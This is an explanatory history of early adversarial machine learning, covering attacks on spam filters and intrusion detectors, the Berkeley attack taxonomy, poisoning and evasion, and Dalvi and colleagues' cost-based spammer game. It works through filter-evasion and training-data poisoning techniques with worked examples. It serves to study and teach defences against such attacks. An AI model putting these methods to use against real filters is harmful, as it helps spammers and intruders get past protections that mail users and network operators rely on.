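# Attacker models in early adversarial machine learning (2004 to 2013) and the later turn to norm-bounded perturbations

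## Learned filters and the attackers they faced

Adversarial machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data in settings where somebody gains from their mistakes. It covers attacks, defences and ways of measuring whether a defence works. Between 2004 and 2013, researchers worked mainly on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which watch a computer or network for break-ins. They described attackers by what they wanted, what they could change in an input and what they gave up by making each change. After 2013, most of the work moved to image classifiers and a simpler attacker model, in which the attacker may change a picture by up to a fixed distance and succeeds if the label changes. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complained that a growing number of papers date the field's beginning to 2014, and that work on deep networks has been rediscovering phenomena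 already well explored by then.

Whether the newer attacker model is an improvement depends on the purpose of the older one, which is easiest to understand by looking at the system under attack.

### How a word-based filter decides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, which for mail are spam and legitimate. Programmers can write the sorting rules by hand, as Paul Graham did for about six months. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam remained very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

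A learned classifier gets its rules from examples instead. Given messages labeled as spam or legitimate, the program learns what distinguishes the two. The usual method for mail was naive Bayes, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had tried in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), four years before Graham.

Training consists of counting. For each word, the program compares how often it turns up in spam with how often it turns up in legitimate mail. The logarithm of that ratio is the word's log odds: positive for words commoner in spam, negative for words commoner in legitimate mail, near zero for words that favour neither. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the log odds of its words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the sum like this:

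score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The leading term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent given the class, so "click" followed by "here" counts as two separate pieces of evidence. The filters worked well even though this assumption is false for English.

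Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. In his mail, the word "sex" gave a 0.97 probability of spam, or odds of about 32 to 1 and natural log odds of 3.5. "Sexy" gave a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 and log odds of 4.6. The log odds add up to 8.1, or odds of roughly 3,200 to 1, which matches the 99.97% probability that Graham reported for a message containing both words. He left out the leading term, which represents the overall share of spam, because that share varied so much from hour to hour in his mail that it seemed worthless as a predictor (*Better Bayesian Filtering*, 2003).

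His program scored only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and it blocked a message when the combined probability reached 0.9, which corresponds to a total score of about 2.2. In one of his examples, a spam message contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", at +4.6 each, and "shortest" and "mandatory", at −3.0 each. The other ten words had weaker scores, some positive and some negative. The total was 2.23, so the filter blocked the message by a margin of only 0.03. Replacing "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words that indicated spam, with another word that indicated legitimate mail as strongly as "sorry" would have lowered the score below zero.

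No single word is enough to block a message in this calculation. Graham counted that as a strength, since an ordinary email that mentions sex will get through because of its other words. But a spammer who has to use a word associated with spam can also try to offset it by adding words associated with legitimate mail.

### Two errors of very different weight

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a malicious input that it lets through. Moving the threshold for blocking reduces one type of error but increases the other. Lowering it blocks more spam but also more legitimate email.

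People who run mail filters worry far more about false positives, legitimate messages blocked as spam, than about spam that gets through. A reader can delete a missed spam in a second, but losing an order or a job offer can do serious harm, and the reader may never find out. Graham judged false positives an order of magnitude worse for most users. He also noted that as a filter improves, users check the mail it caught less, which makes each mistake more dangerous. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only when its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%.

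Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, put a number on the asymmetry. They wrote λ for the count of missed spams that would be as bad as one blocked legitimate message. A filter that minimises total cost should then block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). The right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail:

| What the filter does with suspected spam | λ | Threshold |
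|---|---|---|
| Flags it and leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 |
| Returns it, asking the sender to repost to a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |

The last row sets a very strict standard. Their test collection held 481 spam messages among 2,893, so using no filter would incur a cost of 481, while a filter that caught every spam but blocked one legitimate message would incur a cost of 999. Unsurprisingly, in a companion paper, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos and his co-workers judged the naive Bayes filter not viable for people who delete blocked mail, even though it caught most spam and rarely erred.

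Filter owners' caution about blocking real mail helps attackers. If an owner requires strong evidence before blocking a message, doubtful messages get through, so a spammer only has to make spam look doubtful. An attacker who can make the filter block real mail can also get the owner to switch it off.

### Intrusion detectors and retraining

Intrusion detectors make the same two errors, but they examine network traffic or program behaviour instead of words. A signature-based detector raises an alarm when something matches a pattern from a known intrusion, such as a string of bytes from a particular worm. It seldom flags innocent traffic, but it misses intrusions nobody has catalogued. An anomaly-based detector raises an alarm when something differs too much from its model of normal behaviour. It may catch an intrusion nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms when harmless behaviour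 changes.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote that researchers had turned to machine learning because expert-written rules failed on novel intrusions. They also distinguished an "intrusion", which targets a computer, from an "attack", which targets the learner meant to detect the intrusion.

Mail and traffic both change, so a classifier's owner has to retrain it on newer examples. Graham wanted every mail program to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that the user's deletions would keep the examples current. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well against spammers' tricks, especially with the newest examples duplicated to give them more weight.

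Attackers can supply some of the new examples. Spammers write the spam that goes back into the training set, and an intruder can send traffic to a network whose detector learns what is normal from recent traffic. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that a learner that trains continuously is designed to change, which gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change, and that gradual manipulation may be hard to detect. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) provided some early evidence for mail, reviewing an experiment in which poisoning made a filter mark more legitimate messages as spam. The experimenters' remedies included ignoring common words, since an attacker can guess them.

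Owners had to keep retraining their filters to keep up with spammers, but retraining let the spammers supply some of the training data. Nobody in this period found a way to avoid this problem.

### What a threat model states

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and any claim that a system is secure should be judged against one. Accuracy on past mail is not a substitute, because it covers only the spam that happened to arrive. Graham's improved filter missed only 4 of about 1,750 spams in the month to 10 January 2003, but he acknowledged that spammers had not yet made a serious effort against statistical filters.

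Graham had asked the better question the year before, which was how well spammers could get past the filter if they knew exactly how it worked. Answering it requires an attacker model that also specifies what spammers want and what they can change. Spammers want sales. Graham estimated that at best 15 recipients in a million responded, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and that the business survived only because sending cost next to nothing. Spammers can rewrite any part of their own messages as long as the offer, called the payload, survives, but they cannot change other people's messages.

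Spammers' knowledge is harder to specify. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features (here, the words), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A spammer in 2003 could read the algorithm in Graham's essay and had plenty of spam to study, but had not seen the recipient's private mail. Graham hoped that this missing knowledge would protect users. If every user trained a personal filter, each filter would have different word scores, and a spammer could no longer test and revise a message on a copy of the filter until it got through.

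Barreno and colleagues were less sure that secrecy helps much. They argued that an adversary who knows anything about the task can guess part of the training data, and they followed standard security practice in assuming that the algorithm is public. Personal training also leaves a filter or detector with few examples, all from one site, and no information about attacks that have just hit other sites.

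### Spam around 2004

The attackers were already busy when researchers came to model them. John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free naive Bayes mail sorter, and read a great deal of spam to improve it. Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, catalogued what he found:

- an invisible comment in the middle of "millionaire", so that a filter saw two fragments where the reader saw a word
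- white words on a white background
- a whole news story about Iraq inside a fake formatting tag, which mail programs did not display
- a table that spelled out the sales pitch in vertical slices
- plain disguises, such as M O R T G A G E and "V1DE0"

His remedy was nearly always better parsing, so that the filter would work on roughly what a human sees.

Graham thought most of these tricks were backfiring. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Once a misspelling has entered the training data, it is stronger evidence of spam than the word it hides, though he admitted that the gap would be smaller for people whose mail did not discuss spam. Random dictionary words mostly had little net effect. Messages with a line or two of neutral text and a link did get past his filter, but he saw them as a retreat, since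 each extra click loses customers.

Less comforting numbers from the time came from Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, who compared two samples of Hotmail spam taken about a year apart. According to Apache's wiki notes on his 2004 talk, the average message used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004, and the share of spam with links to respectable sites, added as camouflage, rose from zero to 10%. This probably means both that filters were making spammers work harder and that the extra work was worthwhile. By 2008 the filter author Zdziarski, in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, was recalling with some irony that most of his colleagues had expected Bayesian filters to fight their battles for them, and that a game of cat and mouse had followed.

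Spam fighters met each January at the MIT Spam Conference. In 2003, Paul Judge of the mail security company CipherTrust argued there that spam had become an information security problem, according to the summary in *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (Devers, 2003). The 2004 programme covered much more than classifiers. *MIT Spam Conference* (johnseq, 2004), a viewer's report on the webcast, describes engineers from Yahoo, Microsoft and Brightmail discussing the problem of billions of spam messages a day, a lawyer discussing the new American spam law, and a scheme to make senders use computing time as postage. More than one speaker compared the likely solution to a cocktail of drugs. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) addressed the limit that the best filters seemed to have reached, and Graham-Cumming presented an experiment in beating a trained filter.

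Academic researchers had mostly studied a simpler problem, training a filter on one part of a fixed collection of messages and measuring its accuracy on the other. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, urged them to study the problem as it occurs in a live mail account, where, among other difficulties, the proportion of spam keeps changing. He compared the spam in one archive with his own saved email, week by week through 2002, and found that spam's share ranged from about 67% to 99%. In a month of another user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. If a false positive is weighted ten times as heavily as a false negative, that daily variation covers nearly half of the scale on which he compared filters, so the filter that does best in a benchmark at one spam rate may well do worse than others at a different rate.

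The content of spam also changes over time. Fawcett ran a statistical test on a year of spam to find words that suddenly became frequent, and found that "nigeria" and "lagos" surged together in one week and "christmas" surged late in the year. He wrote that data miners do not treat the source of their data as something that will react to them, although spammers do react. He suggested hiding one's methods, building in deception, or redeploying faster than spammers can adapt.

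His evidence that spam drifts is much better than his evidence that spammers react to filters. Christmas spam, for example, would surge even if no filter existed. For the reaction to filters, he offered a history of tricks and some examples of mangled text, but he did not measure the reaction or explain what a spammer would do next. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues stated the missing distinction in *Adversarial Classification* (2004): methods for drifting data allow the source to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

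### A chronology, 2002 to 2013

- 2002: Graham's *A Plan for Spam*; Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*.
- 2003: Graham-Cumming's *The Spammer's Compendium*.
- 2004: Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*; Dalvi and colleagues' *Adversarial Classification*; in July, the first Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, where, as Hicks (2004), in *Academics Enlist in Spam Battle*, reported, university and industry researchers presented vetted papers in place of product pitches.
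- 2005: Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, and a second paper by the same pair on reverse engineering a classifier.
- 2006: Barreno and colleagues' *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*; Newsome and colleagues on malicious training data.
- 2007: a workshop on adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* to follow.
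- 2008: *Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*.
- 2012: Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*; in September, a workshop on machine learning for computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.
- 2013: Biggio and colleagues' *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*; and, in December, the first version of Szegedy and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper on image classifiers from which many later authors date the whole field.

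## Three questions that classify an attack

By 2006 researchers had published several attacks on learned filters and detectors, and each paper described its attacker differently. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a common scheme that sorts attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. The group revised the scheme twice but kept these three properties. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied it to a formal game, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added another kind of harm and a fuller account of what attackers can do and know.

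Influence describes whether the attacker affects training. In a causative attack, now usually called poisoning, the attacker changes the classifier by controlling some of its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and targets the trained classifier. The name "exploratory" fits the 2006 version better, where these attackers mainly tried to discover information about the learner, for instance by probing it. By 2010 the definition covered any attack that exploits a classifier's errors without affecting training. The most common form of exploratory attack is now called evasion.

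The security violation is the harm the attack causes. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs past the classifier as false negatives, which is what a virus author wants. An availability attack causes so many errors that the classifier becomes unusable, or makes it block legitimate users. In the 2010 paper's example, an unscrupulous merchant wants a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

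Specificity describes how narrow a range of inputs the attack concerns. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any input of a broad class. The group treated specificity as a continuous scale and split it in two for convenience.

### Eight kinds of attack on a spam filter

The three properties vary independently, as Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, pointed out, so there are at least eight kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues gave a spam example for each in 2010:

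| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mistrain the filter to miss one particular spam | Mistrain the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mistrain the filter to miss any one of many variants of a spam | Mistrain the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam until it gets through | Flood one chosen inbox with replies to forged mail |
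| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many spams and use whichever gets through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies to forged mail |

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a decoy, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same nine words, though the decoy repeats "you", so a filter that records only which words are present treats them as identical. If the owner trains the filter on the decoy as legitimate mail, the log odds of all nine words fall and the real spam scores lower. The attack works only if the owner retrains the filter before the campaign starts. It is harder to lower the log odds of words like "Viagra", which are already strong evidence of spam.

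The causative availability attack instead makes the filter block normal mail. The attacker sends messages that contain both an obvious sales pitch and many ordinary words. When the recipient files them as spam, the filter learns to associate the ordinary words with spam.

The exploratory availability cells are the weakest part of the table. In the example, a spammer sends out a huge campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. The victim then receives so many bounced messages, vacation replies and angry demands to stop that they can no longer find their real mail. The filter may have made no errors, since the replies are not spam. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were not common. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over training has better ways to do it. They suggested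 that an attacker could still forge intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host, which the system then blocks, or send a filter so many images that processing them delays the mail. In a similar table years later, Biggio and Roli left the cell for availability attacks on test data empty.

According to Huang and colleagues, the known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which spammers disguised suspicious words or added innocent ones. The table was therefore more useful for identifying attacks nobody had tried yet than for describing what spammers were doing. Barreno used it to find neglected kinds of attack, which led the group to poison the training data of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, so that it blocked legitimate mail.

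### The attack as a game

The 2010 version also describes each attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. An exploratory attack goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a set of labelled examples into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the inputs that the finished classifier will face.
3. Some source that the attacker does not control supplies a training set X.
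4. The defender runs the procedure and gets a classifier, f = H(X).
5. The attacker runs A_E, using whatever he knows about X and f, and this determines the distribution from which the evaluation set E comes.
6. The players add up the cost over the evaluation set:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), for every (x, y) in E

Here x is an input, f(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and y is its true label. C is the cost to the defender, and a negative cost is a benefit. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they did not think their arguments depended on this.

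Influence determines which choices the attacker can make. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses, at step 2, a procedure A_T that shapes the distribution from which the training set is drawn. The remaining steps are the same, but f now depends partly on the attacker's choice. A causative attacker can therefore cause f to make errors, instead of having to look for errors it already makes, as an exploratory attacker must.

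The other two properties determine the cost function, C. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack puts them on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads them over many. Suppose the filter misses six spams and blocks two legitimate messages in an evaluation set of 100. If C gives one point for each error the attacker wants, an indiscriminate integrity attacker scores 6 and an indiscriminate availability attacker scores 2. A targeted integrity attacker who cares about only one spam scores 1 if the filter misses it and 0 otherwise.

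Ordinary machine learning assumes stationarity, which means that the training data and later data come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a classifier chosen because it makes few errors on the training set should also make few errors later. In the game, the attacker chooses the later distribution and may also influence the training distribution, so the assumption fails. Barreno and colleagues called learning under these conditions "the crux of the secure learning problem".

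When a classifier is retrained, the game repeats. Each player then tries to keep its total loss low across all rounds and can use everything revealed in earlier ones.

The game helps to state problems more than to solve them, because somebody still has to supply the attacker's procedures and the costs for each application. Huang and colleagues dropped the cost sum from their version, which ends by comparing the classifier's predictions with the true labels. The three properties also leave out what an attacker loses by changing an input. Barreno and colleagues did mention that a disguised spam message may sell less, and C could reflect this because it takes the message as an argument. But classifying an attack as, say, an indiscriminate exploratory integrity attack doesn't determine how much the spammer can disguise a message before it sells too little to be worth sending.

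### Availability, integrity and privacy

The group's definition of availability varied. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called it a broader class than integrity and required enough false negatives and false positives to make the system effectively unusable. In 2008, Barreno described it as aimed at false positives. The 2010 definition was denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues included both kinds of error again in their list of definitions, but a few lines later they explained availability as the incorrect blocking of harmless inputs.

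The choice of definition matters for an attack that makes a filter miss nearly all spam. The owner will probably switch such a filter off, so the attack might count as an availability attack under the 2006 definition. If attacks are classified by the type of error they cause, it is an integrity attack. Later authors avoided this difficulty by classifying attacks by their effect on the system. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) defined an integrity violation as one in which malicious activity evades detection without compromising normal operation, and an availability violation as one that compromises normal operation.

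"Integrity" took on a much wider meaning in research on neural networks. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) used it to mean the correctness of the classifier's output, so any wrong label is a violation. By this definition, getting a harmless file blocked is an integrity attack, although the Berkeley papers use it as the standard example of an availability attack.

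Huang and colleagues added privacy as another violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as something about the people whose data went into training. Barreno and colleagues had noted in 2006 that knowing a classifier's decision boundary might let an adversary do this, but their table had no place for it. Privacy violations also fit poorly into the game, which is scored by misclassifications, because an attacker who is after private data may not cause any. The 2011 paper therefore treats privacy separately, mostly through differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's data.

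### How "targeted" changed its meaning

In the Berkeley papers, a targeted attack aims at a particular input, such as one spam message that has to get through, or at a particular victim, such as the inbox in the forged-reply example. Whether a targeted attack is harder than an indiscriminate one depends on the violation. A targeted integrity attack is harder because the attacker needs one specific intrusion to get through, rather than just any intrusion. Availability attacks are harder when they are indiscriminate, since the attacker has to ruin the classifier for everybody.

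Papernot and colleagues used the word for something else. They listed four goals for an attacker:

- making the classifier less confident
- causing any wrong label
- producing an input that gets a chosen label ("targeted misclassification")
- changing a specific input so that it gets a chosen label

The new meaning soon became standard. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input close to a valid one that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. It calls untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, "strictly less powerful" and leaves them out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still uses "targeted" this way, for an example that starts in one class and ends up in another, chosen class.

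The word was available for a second use because the early papers had dealt only with two classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that avoiding the right label is therefore the same as obtaining a chosen wrong one. Barreno and colleagues noticed that SpamBayes has three labels (spam, legitimate and unsure), but they left the analysis of more than two classes for future work, arguing that most systems make one fundamental distinction in practice.

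An image classifier may have a thousand classes, so both distinctions are needed. Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced the term "error specificity" for the new one. An error-specific attacker wants one chosen wrong label, and an error-generic attacker will take any wrong label. They kept "targeted" for its old meaning and explained in a footnote that the newer usage could cause confusion, and Biggio and Roli repeated the footnote almost word for word. Few people seem to have followed them. With a face-recognition camera at an office door, the two distinctions give four different attacks:

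| | Any wrong answer will do (error-generic) | Only one wrong answer will do (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person (targeted in the old sense) | One employee is unrecognisable to the camera | One employee passes for the director |
| Anybody (indiscriminate in the old sense) | Staff in general are unrecognisable to the camera | Anybody can pass for the director |

In the Berkeley papers "targeted" means the top row, and in most papers since 2015 it means the right-hand column. The newer meaning is less informative for security applications. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that malware defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, not the reverse. Those defenders need to know which direction of error the attacker wants, which the older distinction between integrity and availability already captured.

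### A few inputs at will, or every input a little

The game must still limit the attacker's moves, because a learner that takes all its examples from the attacker will learn almost nothing useful. Huang and colleagues described two ways to set this limit.

In the insertion model, the attacker controls a small share of the data completely. A spammer can write any message at all but can get only so many of them into the training set, so the strength of the attack is the number of messages. There is a well-known theoretical result for this kind of attacker, which Kearns and Li proved in 1993. As Barreno and colleagues report it, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

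β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, this comes to just under 4.8% of the examples. It is a worst case over all learning problems, and is a poor guide to how much poisoned data a particular spam filter can tolerate.

In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only to a limited degree. Huang and colleagues used it for a detector that watches traffic volumes across a backbone network. Each data point covers a slice of time and includes many other people's traffic, so an attacker cannot invent one. He can add traffic to existing data points, and the strength of the attack is the amount he adds.

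The appropriate attacker model depends on the features as well as the source of the data. A spam filter has an enormous number of features, one for each possible word, and an attacker can only include or omit each word. But a single message can include thousands of words. The network detector had just 54 features, one for each link, but each could take a wide range of values, so a few large changes could do a lot of damage. Its attacker model therefore included restrictions that followed from the setting. The attacker could not exceed a link's capacity, remove other people's traffic or falsify the network's own reports.

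They also considered who assigns the labels. Outsiders can usually create only malicious data, and they do not choose how the defender labels it. When one person or a small organisation trains the filter, the authors thought it would be hard to trick users into filing spam as legitimate mail, but more realistic to get them to file something odd as spam. They concluded that integrity attacks that depend on spam being labelled as legitimate were unrealistic for SpamBayes, and worked on availability attacks instead. The decoy about the watch has this problem, because it works only if the recipient files a stranger's peculiar message as legitimate. Web mail is different because some of the users who supply the labels may be spammers.

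The later attacker, who can change a picture by up to a fixed distance, is an alteration attacker working on the inputs to a trained classifier. In the network example, the limit on changes came from what an intruder could physically do to the traffic. The limit on pixel changes isn't derived from the setting in this way, so it needs a separate justification.

### What the attacker knows

Both later papers kept the 2006 assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Barreno and colleagues added that the attacker often knows something about the training data too, perhaps from eavesdropping on the network while the detector was learning. They preferred overestimating the attacker to underestimating him, as computer security researchers commonly do.

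Huang and colleagues based the assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because the system becomes insecure once somebody finds out the secret. But they also warned that testing only against an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data may be too pessimistic. Such an attacker can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it, so a defender might reject a filter that no actual attacker could beat. They recommended working out what a realistic attacker could learn, then measuring how much each piece of knowledge helps the attacker.

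They went through what a defender could hope to keep secret:

- The algorithm: a secret random ingredient might help, but they knew of no strong guarantees that it would.
- The features: secrecy is possible for features built specially for one system, but many features are standard, such as single words in text classification, and an attacker can approximate others with simpler ones.
- The data: this is the most reasonable thing to protect, because many systems already guard users' data for other reasons. Even so, a spammer knows which messages he has sent to the filter.

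In their own experiments, they varied the attacker's knowledge. One SpamBayes attacker knew only the victim's language, a second knew which words were common in email, and a third knew part of the specific message he wanted the filter to block. For the network detector, they included an attacker who knew all future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but including the case showed them the limits of the attack.

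An attacker can also learn about a system by probing it, since even a "Request denied" response gives him information. Barreno and colleagues argued, but did not prove, that an attacker who knows nothing about the type of decision boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while a few well-chosen probes may be enough if he knows the algorithm. Their argument is a good reason to treat algorithm secrecy and data secrecy together, since an attacker who knows either the algorithm or the data can use that knowledge to learn about the other.

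### From sorting attacks to simulating them

A taxonomy alone is of little help in choosing between two spam filters. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) turned the taxonomy into a procedure for testing classifiers before deployment. The designer specifies an attacker, works out that attacker's best strategy, generates the resulting data and measures how the classifier performs on it.

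The specification covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal combines the security violation and the specificity, and takes the form of a function that the attacker tries to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) credits Laskov and Kloft with suggesting such a function. Knowledge covers the same four items as in the later survey by Biggio and Roli, plus any feedback from the classifier. Capability covers influence, which had previously been a separate axis, as well as the proportions of each class, which examples the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much, given that a malicious input has to keep working.

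Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote the framework as a single optimisation problem:

D* = the D′ in Φ(D) that maximises A(D′, θ)

D is the attacker's initial set of inputs, Φ(D) contains all the modified versions that his capability allows, θ is his knowledge, and A measures how well a modified version serves his goal. The same formula covers poisoning and evasion. If the attacker knows everything, the result is an estimate of the worst damage he could do. Otherwise, he can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it and attack that classifier.

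Biggio and colleagues applied their procedure to spam. Their attacker wants to get as much spam as possible through the filter. He knows the filter completely and cannot touch the training data, but he can insert or disguise up to n_max words per message. Like naive Bayes, the filter adds up word weights, and it passes a message as legitimate if the total is below zero. The attacker's best strategy is to go through the words in descending order of absolute weight, disguising words in the message that count towards spam and inserting missing words that count towards legitimate mail, until he has made n_max changes. If a message scores +2.2 and contains "madam" with a weight of +4.6, misspelling that word lowers the score to −2.4.

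The experiment used the first 20,000 messages of a public collection in chronological order, half for training and half for testing. It compared two types of linear classifier, each with four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words, by how much spam they caught at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a conventional test gave no reason to prefer any of them. All of them got worse as n_max rose, and all the spam in the test set got through once n_max reached between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter.

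Plotting performance against attack strength was the main practical improvement on the taxonomy. Biggio and Roli later called this plot a security evaluation curve, and recommended it because a classifier that is more accurate without an attack may be less robust under one.

The spam example also simplifies the attacker in a way that later became common. It treats the number of changed words as a distance and limits it to n_max. Every change counts the same, whether the spammer adds "sorry" at the bottom of the message or garbles the name of the product. The framework requires a malicious input to keep working, but the experiment doesn't check whether anyone would still buy from a message with 50 altered words.

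## The spammer who weighs costs against profit

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) models a spammer who incurs a cost for each word he changes and earns something for each spam delivered. The model sets no fixed limit on how many words he can change, but he gives up on a message when disguising it would cost more than delivery is worth. The paper derives his best strategy against a naive Bayes filter, then the best filter against that strategy.

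### What each side gains and pays

The game has two players, the owner of a filter and a spammer. The symbol + stands for spam and − for legitimate mail. The owner's payoff from a message is U_C(label, truth), where label is the filter's verdict and truth is the message's actual class. Correct verdicts have positive payoffs and errors have negative ones. The owner may also pay V_i to measure feature i. Reading a word costs almost nothing, so the spam experiments did not test measurement costs. These costs matter more in areas like counter-terrorism, where measuring a feature can require a large staff and intrude on millions of people.

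The spammer's payoff, U_A(label, truth), is positive when his spam gets through. He pays W_i(x_i, x_i′) to change feature i from x_i to x_i′, and nothing for a feature he leaves alone. The cost of turning a whole message x into x′, written W(x, x′), is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. His strategy A turns each message x into the version he sends, A(x), and he chooses it to maximise

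U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

where C is the filter, y is the true class, and P(x, y) is how often such a message occurs. He cannot alter legitimate mail.

The spammer would gain ΔU_A = U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +) by getting a single blocked spam past the filter. He looks for the lowest-cost disguise that would get it through, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. If it costs less than ΔU_A, he uses it; otherwise he sends the message as it is.

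The spammer's cost of changing an email can include lost sales as well as effort. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't modify his emails so much that they stop helping to sell his product. The model therefore needs no separate rule to protect the payload, provided that the modeler assigns the right cost to damaging it.

The owner first trains a naive Bayes filter as if no one would disguise spam. The spammer then finds the best response to that filter, and the owner finds the best response to the spammer. Both know all of each other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer also knows every word score in the filter.

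### The cheapest successful disguise

In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues made a correct verdict worth 1 to the owner, while a missed spam cost 1 and a blocked legitimate message cost 10, 100 or 1,000. With a penalty of 10, the filter should block a message when its odds of being spam exceed

[ U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −) ] / [ U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +) ] = (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

A penalty of 1,000 raises the threshold to 500.5. A message's gap is its log odds minus the logarithm of the threshold. The filter blocks messages with a positive gap, so to get one through, the spammer has to lower its log odds by at least the gap.

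Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 if he doesn't. Let gain(i, v) be the amount by which this change lowers the log odds. The cheapest disguise is then the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ W_i(x_i, v) · δ(i, v)

subject to Σ gain(i, v) · δ(i, v) ≥ gap, with at most one new value v for each feature i

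Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0 and the spammer can add any of four innocent words:

| Word | Lowers the log odds by | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 12 |
| B | 1.2 | 4 |
| C | 1.0 | 3 |
| D | 0.9 | 4 |

If every word costs 1, two words are enough. A and B together lower the log odds by 3.2, and A and C lower them by exactly 3.0. If the spammer pays 0.1 per letter instead, A and C cost 1.5, while B, C and D cost only 1.1 and lower the log odds by 3.1. The cheapest disguise now has three words and leaves out A, the most effective word. If getting through is worth only 1.0 to the spammer, even this disguise costs more than he would gain, so he leaves the message unchanged.

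When every word has the same cost, the spammer can add words in order of effectiveness until the message passes. When costs differ, simple rules like this can miss the lowest-cost choice. For a gap of 1.2, a spammer who starts with the word that closes the most of the gap per letter would add C, find that it isn't enough, and then add B, using seven letters when B alone would have been enough with four.

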